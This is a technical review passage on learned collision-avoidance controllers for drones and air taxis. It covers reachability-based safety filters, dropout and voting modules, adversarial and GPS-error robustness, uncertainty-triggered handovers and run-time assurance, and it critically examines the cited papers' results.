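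For the air taxis, a program computed $V$ on a grid with five dimensions: two for relative position, one for relative heading and two for the speeds. This took less than an hour on one graphics processor. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) also describes a long calculation before the flight and a nearly instant table look-up during it. Like the score tables of collision avoidance systems, the air taxi table covers only pairs of aircraft, because adding a third would make it about six million times larger (at 50 grid points per dimension).

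### From a value to a filter

The simplest filter would leave the network's commands unchanged until $V$ has fallen to $r$ and then order the strongest possible manoeuvre. This is safe in theory, but control is rough in practice because the filter may switch rapidly between not intervening and ordering a full-strength manoeuvre. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, addressed this by combining reachability with control barrier functions, which limit how fast a command may use up the safety margin. Such functions are hard to construct for a general system, but reachability supplies one.

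In Layered Safe MARL, the margin is $B(s) = V(s) - r$, and the filter requires

$$\dot{B}(s, a_i, a_j) + \gamma B(s) \ge 0$$

Here $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which the margin changes under the two commands. The filter allows a large margin to shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. The constant $\gamma$ determines how early the filter starts to override the network. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes the same role for the corresponding parameter in its filter.

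For the drones in the corridor, the condition sets a minimum for their combined braking. With a distance of $d$ metres, a closing speed of 1 metre per second and $\gamma = 1$, the margin is $B = d - 1$, and the combined braking must be at least $1 - B$ metres per second squared. The filter requires no braking at 2 metres, 0.5 metres per second squared at 1.5 metres, and 1 metre per second squared at 1 metre, which is the most the two drones can produce together.

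The filter then looks for the smallest change to both aircraft's commands. With $\hat{a}_i$ and $\hat{a}_j$ as the commands that the networks propose, it solves

$$\min_{a_i,\,a_j}\; \|a_i - \hat{a}_i\|^2 + \|a_j - \hat{a}_j\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{B}(s,a_i,a_j) + \gamma B(s) \ge 0$$

Suppose the drones are 1.5 metres apart, the first drone's network proposes no braking and the second's proposes 0.1. Their combined braking is 0.4 short of the required 0.5. Splitting the shortfall equally minimises the total squared change, so the first drone brakes at 0.2 and the second at 0.3.

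Many barrier functions fail at this step. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) point out in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that a barrier condition can require more braking or steering than the vehicle can produce, which leaves the filter without a solution. The value $V$ already accounts for the aircraft's limits, so a suitable pair of commands exists for any single pair of aircraft still inside its safe set.

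Each aircraft runs this calculation itself and carries out only its own part of the solution. The two parts are compatible only if both aircraft solve the same problem, so each needs the command that the other's network proposes, as well as the other's position and speed. If each drone's calculation wrongly assumed that the other was about to brake at 0.5, both calculations would satisfy the condition and neither drone would brake.

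### Cooperative and worst-case intruders

The filter described so far assumes a cooperative intruder, meaning that the other aircraft runs the same filter and follows its half of the output.

If the intruder may not cooperate, the ownship has to assume the worst. *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021) defines the unsafe states here as those from which one vehicle has no control that keeps it safe against the other's worst-case strategy. Choi, Aloor and colleagues call the corresponding value $V_{worst}$ and calculate it by assuming that the ownship maximises the closest distance between the two aircraft while the intruder minimises it. The filter then changes only the ownship's command.

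In the corridor, a hostile drone would accelerate towards the ownship while the ownship braked and then flew backwards. The gap would shrink by another 2 metres before the ownship matched the intruder's top speed, so the ownship would have to react at a distance of 2.5 metres instead of 1 metre.

The same effect occurs when air taxis turn. Suppose two air taxis meet head-on at 110 knots and need 2,200 feet of separation. If both turn right at the maximum rate, they can start turning when they are about 4,600 feet apart. But if the ownship turns right and the intruder turns left, the intruder stays in front of it, and the distance falls to about 890 feet. A filter that plans for that left turn intervenes in many harmless encounters, as does a shield computed against the worst case.

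### Three aircraft and the leaky corner

The corridor now has a third drone. The middle drone hovers while the other two approach it from opposite sides at 0.6 metres per second, each starting 0.75 metres away. Considered alone, the left-hand pair is safe, because if the left drone brakes and the middle one backs away, the gap between them shrinks by only 0.18 metres, to 0.57 metres. The right-hand pair is safe in the same way, and the two outer drones can also avoid each other.

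But the middle drone can't back away from both outer drones. Each outer drone needs 0.36 metres to stop, so if the middle drone stays where it is, both end up 0.39 metres from it. If it moves away from one, it gets even closer to the other. A loss of separation is therefore already unavoidable, even though each of the three pairs is safe when considered separately.

Researchers call such states a leaky corner. In two dimensions, drones can often escape sideways, so these states are harder to recognise. Choi, Aloor and colleagues simulated one with three air taxis. The first flew at 110 knots towards two others about 1.3 kilometres ahead. One of those approached it head-on at 60 knots and the other diagonally at 110 knots. Every pair started inside its own safe set and all three aircraft tried to avoid each other, but they still lost separation.

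*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes the same weakness for robots among moving obstacles, because pairwise coordinates don't directly represent the joint geometry of the scene.

### What Proposition 1 guarantees

Nobody can cheaply compute the leaky corners themselves, so Choi, Aloor and colleagues describe a smaller region that avoids them. Their Proposition 1 has two conditions for an aircraft and the neighbours it observes:

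- it can still avoid each neighbour if that neighbour cooperates ($V \ge r$)
- at most one neighbour is so close that the worst case would be unsafe ($V_{worst} < r$).

If both hold, there are manoeuvres that keep this aircraft separated from all its neighbours indefinitely. It coordinates with the one close neighbour, while each of the others is far enough away to keep clear of it whatever it does. (As printed, $V_{worst}$ measures whether the aircraft can escape its neighbours, while the proof needs the neighbours to be able to escape the aircraft. These can differ when speeds differ. A condition that holds for every combination of speeds and headings covers both.)

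The proposition shows that suitable manoeuvres exist, but not that the filter finds them. The guarantee also holds only from one aircraft's perspective, as noted in Remark 3 of the paper, so two neighbours that both keep clear of the first aircraft may still get in each other's way. Ruling this out would require analysing every combination of interactions, which Choi, Aloor and colleagues call an open problem. They rely on the network learning to avoid such situations.

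Evaluating both values for every neighbour would also take a lot of computation, so the network's training instead uses a simple distance called the potential conflict range. This is the smallest distance beyond which even a worst-case intruder poses no threat, for any heading and speed. Choi, Aloor and colleagues give a range of 1 metre for the drones and 4,600 feet for air taxis with a separation of 2,200 feet.

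Both numbers seem too short for that definition. They match the distances at which a cooperating pair has to react at normal speed, as in the corridor and in the head-on encounter above, where a turn the wrong way brought the air taxis within 890 feet. At full speed, two drones heading straight for each other from 1 metre apart would lose separation even if both did everything they could to avoid it. The filter doesn't use this range, so its protection for a single pair is unaffected. But a network that learns to keep all but one neighbour outside the printed range may not meet the conditions of Proposition 1.

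### One neighbour at a time

For each aircraft, the filter handles only the neighbour with the smallest margin $B$. This is a better choice than the nearest neighbour because $B$ also depends on closing speed. In the corridor, a drone 1.2 metres away and closing at 1 metre per second leaves a margin of 0.2 metres, while a drone 0.8 metres away that is no longer approaching leaves 0.3 metres.

The calculation assumes that the chosen neighbour will do its share to avoid a collision, but that neighbour may have chosen a different aircraft. In the corridor with three drones, suppose the left drone is slightly closer to the middle one than the right drone is. The middle drone then backs away to the right. The right drone calculates how hard to brake as if the middle drone were retreating from it, but the middle drone is approaching. The pairwise guarantee applies only to what Choi, Aloor and colleagues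 call a potential collision pair, in which each aircraft is the other's most urgent neighbour.

A central filter could handle all pairs together. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained drones with such a filter. It needs every drone's position and proposed command. Its computing time grew from 0.3 milliseconds for three drones to 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, a third of the time between commands. When the drones have limited acceleration, the filter isn't guaranteed to have a solution in every state, so it allows small violations at a penalty.

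Xu and colleagues avoid this dead end for road vehicles by checking, before every step, that all vehicles could still brake to a stop along their routes without colliding. If that condition holds now, the filter can always maintain it. The method works for cars and would suit hovering drones, but a winged air taxi can't stop in midair. The closest it could come is flying a holding circle, which is about 600 metres across at 60 knots and the maximum turn rate, and each aircraft would need its own circle.

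### Training with the filter

The network extends InforMARL, an existing learning method that can handle any number of neighbouring aircraft because it represents an aircraft and its neighbours as a graph. Neighbours share their relative position, speed and goal. The reward encourages each aircraft to reach its waypoints at the right heading and speed. For air taxis, the reward depends on the shortest time an aircraft limited in how sharply it can turn would need to reach the next waypoint. This teaches air taxis to fly a full circle after missing a waypoint.

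If the filter constantly pushes aircraft away from each other from the first training step, an untrained policy may never learn to get through a shared waypoint and may instead learn to stay away. Choi, Aloor and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, in which training gradually gets harder. The first half of training has no filter and no safety penalty. The filter then comes on with a required separation of zero, which grows to its full value along with the potential conflict range. Separation violations are common early in this training, so it is suitable only for a simulator.

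They also added a penalty for crowding. With $d_j$ as the distance to neighbour $j$, it is

$$C = \sum_{j:\; d_j < r_{conflict}} (r_{conflict} - d_j)\; d_j\; \max(0, -\dot{d}_j)$$

and it applies only when at least two neighbours are inside the potential conflict range. The last factor is the speed of approach, so a neighbour that is flying away adds nothing. If two drones approach a third at 0.5 metres per second from 0.8 and 0.9 metres away, the penalty is 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125. If the second is still 1.1 metres away, the penalty is zero, because the filter can handle the remaining one.

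This is more selective than the graded penalties of the speed-advisory agents, which discourage every close approach. It also avoids the instability of Lagrangian training.

### Nine ways to train the drones

The ablation compares nine training methods in simulation, with 100 runs per method in each scenario. Scenario 1 resembles training, with four drones and two waypoints each. Scenario 2 has six drones and three waypoints, two of which all the drones share, as in an air corridor. Scenario 3 simulates the later flights of three real drones.

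The filter stayed on for all nine during the tests. According to the appendix, no drone violated its separation distance except in runs of the first scenario that started with drones already too close. The table therefore gives the average number of waypoints reached, followed by the percentage of the recorded data in which several aircraft were inside the potential conflict range. This percentage, which the paper calls "conflict", measures crowding rather than predicted losses of separation.

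| Variant | Filter in training | Penalty | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | none | 1.62 / 8.7 | 2.11 / 21.9 | 2.14 / 16.2 |
| 2 | no | too close | 1.67 / 7.1 | 2.06 / 19.7 | 2.40 / 16.0 |
| 3 | no | crowding | 1.76 / 6.6 | 2.26 / 19.7 | 2.41 / 14.9 |
| 4 | yes, no curriculum | none | 1.58 / 7.2 | 2.20 / 17.1 | 2.17 / 13.4 |
| 5 | yes | none | 1.75 / 5.3 | 2.33 / 16.9 | 2.78 / 11.8 |
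| 6 | yes | too close | 1.67 / 5.9 | 2.27 / 17.0 | 2.42 / 15.0 |
| 7 | yes | negative margin $B$ | 1.71 / 5.3 | 2.32 / 15.8 | 2.54 / 11.2 |
| 8 | yes | filter intervention | 1.26 / 2.7 | 1.74 / 6.9 | 2.20 / 8.6 |
| 9 (full method) | yes | crowding | 1.78 / 5.4 | 2.42 / 15.1 | 2.71 / 10.8 |

Variant 8 had by far the least crowding in every scenario. It also reached the fewest waypoints in the first two, though variants 1 and 4 reached slightly fewer in the third. Its penalty grows with the size of the filter's correction, and a drone can avoid most corrections by staying away from the others. But the other drones are often near the waypoints, so a drone that avoids them reaches fewer waypoints. Crowding alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a variant.

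The curriculum clearly helps. It is the only difference between variants 4 and 5, and it raised the number of waypoints in all three scenarios, from 2.17 to 2.78 in the third. Training with the filter reduced crowding in every matched comparison, but average travel times in the first scenario were marginally longer in two of the three comparisons, so Choi, Aloor and colleagues are not quite right that it improved all metrics.

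The crowding penalty contributes much less here. The full method reached a few more waypoints than variant 5 in the first two scenarios and a few fewer in the third. Variant 5 had the shortest average travel time in all three. For drones that can stop and wait, most of the improvement comes from training with the filter under a curriculum.

### What the network learns while the filter is on

These tests don't show how the networks would fly without the filter, because it stayed on. Gadipudi and colleagues tested this with their own drones by removing a filter from a network that had trained with it throughout, using a standard learning method. The network then collided in 98.3% of episodes.

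Like an agent trained behind an action mask, the network never encountered the consequences of its blocked commands. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that it can even learn to rate those commands too highly, because the flight continues normally after each correction.

Their remedy trains the network on the corrected commands instead of its own proposals. Near-collisions rarely occur while the filter is on, so the network is also trained to imitate the filter's outputs in artificial near-collision states. In the same scenario, with three drones and four obstacles, this network had no collisions without the filter. With 16 drones and two obstacles, a setting it had never trained on, it collided in 7% of episodes.

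The curriculum in Layered Safe MARL differs in that the network trains without a filter for the first half. That half also has no safety penalty, so nothing directly trains the network to maintain separation. In the second half, the filter handles separation. It is unknown whether the crowding penalty teaches the network enough about separation to fly safely without the filter.

### Eight drones, and three real ones

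Choi, Aloor and colleagues also compared their method with two alternatives. One, DG-PPO, learns its own barrier function without a model of the aircraft. The other uses a hand-designed exponential barrier function, a type that ignores limits on acceleration. All the learned policies were trained with four drones.

All three methods did well in the test with four drones. In the test with eight, the drones started in two parallel lines with their goals in random order. They were closer than the separation distance in 9.1% of the recorded data with DG-PPO and 8.8% with the exponential barrier. With Layered Safe MARL, there were no violations and every drone reached its goal.

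The result is impressive, but the paper overstates it by saying that the method "guarantees 100% safety" here. The claim rests on 25 runs, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%, and Remark 3 rules out a guarantee for this many drones. The comparison with DG-PPO is also uneven, since only one of the two methods had an exact model of how the drones move.

Three real Crazyflies then flew through two shared waypoints to separate landing spots. With the full method, they finished in 12.95 seconds. With a network trained without the filter, they took 25.29 seconds, because one drone missed its first waypoint and had to go round again.

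The filter was on in both flights, although the project page, *Layered-Safe-MARL* (2025), labels the slower policy "with safety filter". The time difference therefore measures how well each network works with the filter, not how much time the filter adds. The filter caused the missed waypoint by keeping the drone away from others that were passing through.

The 49% reduction in travel time in the flights probably overstates the typical benefit. In 100 simulated runs of the same course, travel times averaged 16.91 seconds for the full method and 19.08 seconds for the network trained without the filter or penalty, a reduction of 11%.

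### Air taxis over San Francisco Bay

In the air taxi study's hypothetical scenarios, the central traffic control system fails in heavy traffic. The traffic level, about 125 trips an hour from each landing site, is based on estimates of future demand. Aircraft must stay at least 1,500 feet apart. In the merging scenario, eight aircraft from different places around the northern bay join one corridor to San Francisco. In the intersection scenario, 16 aircraft fly along two corridors that cross.

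Choi, Aloor and colleagues ran each scenario 25 times with three policies. The first, a safety-blind policy, had trained without the filter or the penalty. The second had trained with the filter under the curriculum but without the penalty, and the third used the full method. They call any distance below 1,500 feet a near-collision, which this report counts as a loss of separation, not a near mid-air collision.

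| Scenario and policy | Mean travel time | Share in loss of separation | Share with crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, safety-blind | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging, no penalty | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging, full method | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Intersection, safety-blind | 987.4 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Intersection, no penalty | 780.5 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Intersection, full method | 660.8 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

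The researchers don't state explicitly in the paper that the filter was on in these tests, but on the project page they label the safety-blind policy's runs in both scenarios "safety filtered", and they do the same for its merging runs on their conference poster. The full method includes the filter. The no-penalty runs have no such label, but the filter was probably on for them too, since a comparison that turned it off only for those runs would make little sense.

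The full method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios compared with the safety-blind policy. Much of this comes from the crowding penalty, unlike in the drone tests. Compared with the policy trained without the penalty, the full method cut travel time by 27% in the merging scenario and 15% at the intersection. That is plausible, because an air taxi in a crowd can't stop and wait for it to clear. It has to turn away, and may miss its waypoint and have to fly a circle.

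The evidence on separation is weaker. At the intersection, the full method did no better than the safety-blind policy on the share of time aircraft spent too close together, and the policy trained without the penalty had more than twice the share of either. That policy may have learned to rely on the filter, as Gadipudi and colleagues' network did, and then flown into crowds where the filter can't keep aircraft separated. In the merging scenario, however, it lost separation less often than the safety-blind policy.

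Shares of time favour slow policies, as near-collisions per flight hour do. If the shares refer to each aircraft's flight time, an average merging flight spent 0.37 seconds in loss of separation with the safety-blind policy and 0.09 with the full method. At the intersection, it spent 0.57 and 0.37 seconds, so the full method had less loss of separation per flight in both cases. Longer flights also explain why the safety-blind policy had the lowest crowding share when merging. Per flight, it had about 16 seconds of crowding, slightly more than the full method's 14.

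These differences may rest on very few encounters. At one sample per aircraft per second, the 25 merging runs of the full method contain about 90,000 samples, and 0.021% of that is 19 samples. A single pair of aircraft that stayed too close for ten seconds would account for all of them. The safety-blind policy's share comes to about 74 samples, or four such encounters, and the difference between one encounter and four could easily be due to chance.

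### Why losses of separation remain

Most of the remaining losses probably come from encounters with three or more aircraft. In a merging corridor, several aircraft converge from different directions, which is how leaky corners arise, and the filter handles only one neighbour at a time. The drones had no such losses in tests of the same filter design, but they can brake to a halt, so they have far fewer positions from which a conflict is unavoidable.

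The time between commands may also contribute. The barrier condition applies at every instant, but the air taxis update their commands once a second, and two of them meeting head-on, each flying at 110 knots, get about 370 feet closer in that time. Xu and colleagues note that splitting a pair's condition between two vehicles is exact only in continuous time, because the two motions interact over a finite step. A slightly larger protected zone, as in Hoekstra's system, would compensate for much of this error but would not help with leaky corners.

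The pairwise guarantee also depends on exact knowledge of how the aircraft move. Suppose two air taxis flying head-on at 110 knots start turning when they are about 3,660 feet apart, the last moment at which they can still keep 1,500 feet of separation. If both turn 20% more slowly than modelled, they pass about 1,270 feet apart. Choi, Aloor and colleagues suggest learned value functions for aircraft whose behaviour is uncertain, but using them would mean giving up the exact calculation on which the guarantee rests.

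The system works in two dimensions, so it can't use a climb or descent, which is often the easiest way out of crowded airspace. The simulations avoid the issue by assuming outbound traffic flies at a separate altitude.

In the tests with real drones, a motion-capture system measured the drones' positions 100 times a second, and a single laptop ran a separate policy for each drone and sent the commands, so these drones did not sense each other either. Choi, Aloor and colleagues did not examine what happens when aircraft are out of communication range. They also have not flown the method on a fixed-wing aircraft, the type for which some losses of separation still occurred with the filter in simulation.

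## Safety modules for noisy inputs and uncertain networks

Choi and colleagues' filter relies on exact positions and an exact model of how the aircraft move. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, tried to make a trained network safer without such a model or a geometric resolver. Their module, DODA (dropout and data augmentation), runs the network many times for each decision, slightly varying the inputs and the network each time, and combines the outputs into one advisory. The network is the 2020 speed-advisory agent, which issues each airliner an advisory every 12 seconds to slow down, hold its speed or speed up.

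### Disturbed inputs and altered networks

The module addresses two kinds of uncertainty. State uncertainty comes from errors in the inputs, for example from sensors or communication. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the network's weights, which more training data would reduce.

For state uncertainty, the software makes five disturbed copies of the input $s$. It adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to every value, all of which are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and cuts off anything outside that range. It then runs the network once on each copy and issues the advisory with the most votes:

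$$\hat{s}_j = \text{clip}(s + \epsilon_j,\,0,\,1), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{5} [\,a(\hat{s}_j) = a\,]$$

These disturbances can be large. If the heading scale covers the full circle, a disturbance of 0.1 shifts an aircraft's heading value by 36 degrees. Five votes among three advisories can split 2–2–1, and the paper gives no rule for ties.

The module estimates model uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a network in each pass, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so every pass uses a slightly different network. If these networks give different answers, the training data was probably not enough to determine the right one. Guo and colleagues applied dropout to two hidden layers, switched off each unit with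 probability 0.2 and ran five passes per input.

The dropout part draws an advisory at random in proportion to the votes instead of issuing the majority choice, so a 3–2 split for "slow down" gives "slow down" 60% of the time. This is equivalent to picking one of the five passes at random, so each advisory comes out as often as it would if the network ran only once with dropout.

The complete module makes five disturbed copies of the input and runs five altered networks on each. It then draws one advisory per copy and takes the majority of those five. This requires 25 network passes, although five would give the same odds of choosing each advisory.

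The theory behind Monte Carlo dropout assumes that dropout was also on during training. Guo and colleagues say their module works with any trained network without further training, but they don't make clear whether they trained their own network with dropout. If they didn't, the votes measure how robust the network is to missing units, which is not quite the same as uncertainty.

### What a vote can change

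The votes in this example are invented. Two airliners approach a crossing, and the correct advisory for the ownship is "slow down".

| Invented case | Network alone | Votes from five disturbed copies | Advisory issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote corrects a mistake | hold | slow, slow, hold, slow, hold | slow |
| Vote introduces a mistake | slow | hold, hold, slow, hold, slow | hold |
| All copies share a mistake | hold | hold, hold, hold, hold, hold | hold |

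The unanimous mistake could occur where two routes merge if the network trained only on crossings and learned that traffic from that side always passes behind. Dropout may not help, because every altered version of the network comes from the same training. A wrong position report could also cause a unanimous mistake, because the copies scatter around the reported position rather than the true one.

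Voting reinforces whatever the network usually outputs. Suppose only two advisories are possible and each copy independently gives the wrong one 20% of the time. A majority of five is then wrong 5.8% of the time. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Drawing one vote at random, as the dropout part does, leaves the error rates at 20% and 60%.

### Results in three unfamiliar sectors

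Guo and colleagues trained the network in BlueSky on a simple sector and tested it on three others with different routes and intersections. A new aircraft entered each route every three to six minutes. The score is the number of aircraft, apparently out of 30 as in the 2020 tests, that left the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another.

| Sector | Network alone | Disturbed inputs | Dropout | Both |
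|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

(The paper describes these as averages over 50 runs, but 50 whole-number scores can't average 29.93, so some of the figures must rest on a different number.)

Each part improved the score in every sector. With both together, the number of aircraft that lost separation fell from 5.4 to 2.4 per run in sector B, from 4.3 to 0.2 in sector C, and from 6.5 to 5.0 in sector D. But the combination never beat the better single part, and in sectors C and D it did worse than either part alone. The paper gives no standard errors, so the differences between the versions may be due to chance. Still, these results give no reason to prefer the complete module over one of its parts.

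The complete module helped most in dense traffic. When aircraft arrived every 2.6 to 3 minutes, the score rose from 18.80 to 29.20 in sector C and by about four in the other two sectors. With arrivals every six to ten minutes, the gains were between 0.4 and 2.

Dropout's strong performance is surprising because drawing a random vote doesn't average anything. Randomness may help aircraft that all carry the same network. Two aircraft equally far from a crossing may both slow down and stay in conflict, and a random difference between them could resolve the conflict. The voting part may have benefited from less randomness. If the original agent draws its advisory from the network's probabilities, a vote over five passes picks the most likely advisory more often, even without any disturbance. Running the network five times on the undisturbed input would test this, but the experiments don't include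 this test.

The simulator also gave the module accurate inputs with no sensor noise, and the only disturbances were those the module added itself. The results therefore show that the module helps a network in unfamiliar sectors, but not how well it copes with noisy inputs.

Guo and colleagues do not report delays or the number of speed changes. The dropout part could easily increase the number of speed changes, because a steady 3–2 split between "hold" and "slow down" would produce "slow down" in 40% of decisions even if the traffic did not change.

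Even the perfect score in sector C is limited evidence. If it rests on 50 runs, the true rate of runs with a loss of separation could still be as high as 6%. In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023) say that random sampling is inefficient at finding rare failures. They instead trained some aircraft to provoke failures by rewarding them for getting close to others, and used a second program to search for dangerous sector settings. Such a search would be a harder test for the 2021 module, although finding no failures wouldn't prove that none exist.

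### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Deliberate disturbances are more severe than random ones. In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) built SafeDQN-X, a controller that steers one aircraft to a destination through traffic flying at constant heading and speed. They then attacked the controller through its inputs.

The controller has two networks that score the same nine combinations of turns and speed changes. The goal network learns from a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 0.0001 per step. The safety network learns from penalties of 1 for a near mid-air collision and 0.5 for a loss of separation. The controller discards every manoeuvre whose safety score is below the average of the nine, then chooses the remaining manoeuvre with the highest combined score. This works like a learned action mask with a relative threshold,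 so it still allows the less dangerous manoeuvres when all nine are dangerous.

In 500 test cases with ten other aircraft, SafeDQN-X had near-collisions in 2.0% of flights, compared with 11.8% for a single network with the same inputs. But its flights took longer, averaging 316 steps instead of 217. In 1.8% of cases the aircraft hadn't arrived after 1,000 steps, which never happened with the single network.

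The attack calculates which small change in each input most weakens the network's preference for its best-rated manoeuvre, then shifts all inputs at once:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

Here $J$ is a loss that grows as that preference weakens, so the attacker needs access to the network. To avoid detection, the attacker attacks only when the best and worst manoeuvres have very different scores. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, attacking a quarter of the steps raised the near-collision rate as much as attacking every step.

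Of the four controllers compared, only SafeDQN-X got markedly worse as these timed attacks became more frequent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its accurate safety scores, which the attacker can also use to choose when to attack. They recommend keeping a controller's design hidden, but they don't test a defence.

Voting over disturbed copies would probably be a poor defence. In a simplified network that adds up 20 equally weighted inputs, the number SafeDQN-X has, an attack of 0.03 on every input moves the total by 0.6. Random disturbances of up to 0.1 per input largely cancel and typically move the total by only 0.26. If the network only just preferred the right manoeuvre before the attack, about one disturbed copy in 100 would restore that preference, so the majority vote would still pick the wrong manoeuvre.

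### Training for bad positions, or assuming the worst

Two studies from 2026 deal with position errors directly. Both simulate delivery drones that share satellite-based positions with errors of up to 60 metres along each axis, and count it as a near mid-air collision when two drones come within 100 metres of each other.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on corrupted inputs. At each step, with probability $R$, the software replaced the true traffic picture with a false one. The false picture approximated the worst case within the error limits, as rated by an earlier network. Near-collisions stayed close to zero until $R$ reached about 35%, compared with 25% for a network trained on clean inputs. At 95%, the network trained on corrupted inputs averaged about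 5 near-collisions per run, compared with 18 for the other network.

This training may not help with every kind of error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which training with random position noise made only a minor difference to losses of separation. Zongo and colleagues simulated errors that were independent from one step to the next, whereas a real attacker can gradually move a drone's reported position away from its true one. They expect the training to help less in that case. Their proof limits the loss of expected reward but not how close two drones may get.

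*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) instead leaves a trained network unchanged and alters its inputs during flight. The software assumes a maximum error and gives the network the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with it. At the preferred setting, the altered input places each of two drones 42 metres nearer the other along each axis and increases their closing speed. The network then selects the response. Guo and colleagues' copies scatter in all directions, but this shift always makes the situation more dangerous, so it can offset an error that makes an intruder seem too far away.

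Averaged over all error levels, near-collisions fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per run. Zongo and Wei also used the same worst-case picture in an action filter, which overrides speed advisories that violate a barrier condition. The filter made almost no difference. They explain that it checks only one step ahead and can interrupt a longer sequence of speed changes the network has learned.

They still say the action filter offers a certifiable guarantee that altering the inputs does not. But in these simulations, the drones had about as many near-collisions with the filter as without it, even though the filter almost always found an advisory that met its condition.

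Altering the inputs when positions were accurate increased near-collisions from 2 to 8 in 100 runs, although a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in nine. Zongo and Wei also expect the drones to slow down earlier and more often, but they did not measure the resulting delay.

*Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), which plans emergency landings among other aircraft, bounds separation by adding both aircraft's maximum position errors to the required distance. If two drones must stay 100 metres apart and each reported position is at most 60 metres from the true one, a measured distance above 220 metres ensures that they are far enough apart. This holds whatever a network outputs, as long as the error limit is right and the planner can maintain the larger distance. Voting and dropout sampling don't produce such a distance, so even if they reduce failures in simulation, they don't bound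 separation.

### Uncertainty as a trigger

The 2021 module uses its votes to choose an advisory and then discards them. It could also treat disagreement among the votes as a warning, so that a 2–2–1 split makes the aircraft slow down or hands control to another resolver. But the unanimous mistake in the invented example would not trigger this warning.

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) reports that 64% to 89% of unsafe states in drone flights came with signs of uncertainty. A safety module triggered by uncertainty would miss the other 11% to 36%. In the scenarios examined, the first signs appeared at least a few seconds before the unsafe state. That may be enough time for a drone that can stop, but an airliner needs minutes to resolve a conflict by changing speed.

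Designers also have to decide how much disagreement justifies a handover. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a controller for agile drones, compares several predictions of what the drone will observe next, slows down as they diverge and switches to a fallback above a critical level. The level is set using ordinary validation flights and a permitted number of false alarms per mission. For a 30-minute flight with an advisory every 12 seconds, allowing one false handover in ten flights means at most one decision in 1,500 may trigger falsely. This limits unnecessary handovers but not the number of dangerous situations the trigger misses.

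Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set a warning threshold that targets a chosen rate of missed dangers. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses it in a proof of concept that warns test pilots of danger ahead. The standard guarantee requires new flights to resemble the past ones, so it may not hold in unfamiliar traffic, where a network most needs a monitor.

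Wang and colleagues propose using their safety network's output to measure danger. The output was 0.135 in an example they call safe and −0.001 in one they call dangerous. But the safety network receives only penalties, so a correct value cannot be above zero. A fixed threshold on this output would need calibration first.

*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda, 2025) is the closest recent work on keeping aircraft apart. Its method for drones under attack produced shorter paths and more conflict-free flights than robust methods that don't adapt. No 2025 or 2026 study of aircraft separation seems to have tested a handover triggered by a network's uncertainty. The 2021 module would be an easy starting point, because researchers would only have to record its votes and check how often they split in the minutes before a loss of separation.

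## Fallback resolvers that take over from the network

A warning about the network only helps if another program can take control in time to keep the aircraft apart. Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. An untrusted program flies the aircraft until a monitor detects danger, and a switch then hands control to a simpler, trusted program. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. Sha used it in aerospace in 2001 and described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". A fallback ignores the network's command and flies its own manoeuvre, unlike a safety filter, which keeps as much of the command as it can.

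### The parts of the system

In aviation, the usual name is run-time assurance. The current standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for drones. It covers any "complex function", meaning a component that hasn't gone through the accepted aviation design checks. A neural network is one example, and a human pilot can be another. The designer surrounds it with four trusted components:

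- an input manager, which checks sensor data before the other components use them
- a safety monitor, which watches the network's commands, the aircraft's behaviour or both
- a switch, which passes on commands from exactly one source at a time
- one or more recovery functions, which are the fallbacks.

The designer also sets an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross, which for conflict resolution would be the minimum separation, and an inner limit, the trigger threshold. The fallback takes over when the aircraft crosses the inner limit. Ideally, it brings the aircraft back inside the threshold and the network resumes control. ASTM also considers two other outcomes, in which the fallback keeps the aircraft safe but has to stay in control, or fails and the aircraft crosses the outer limit.

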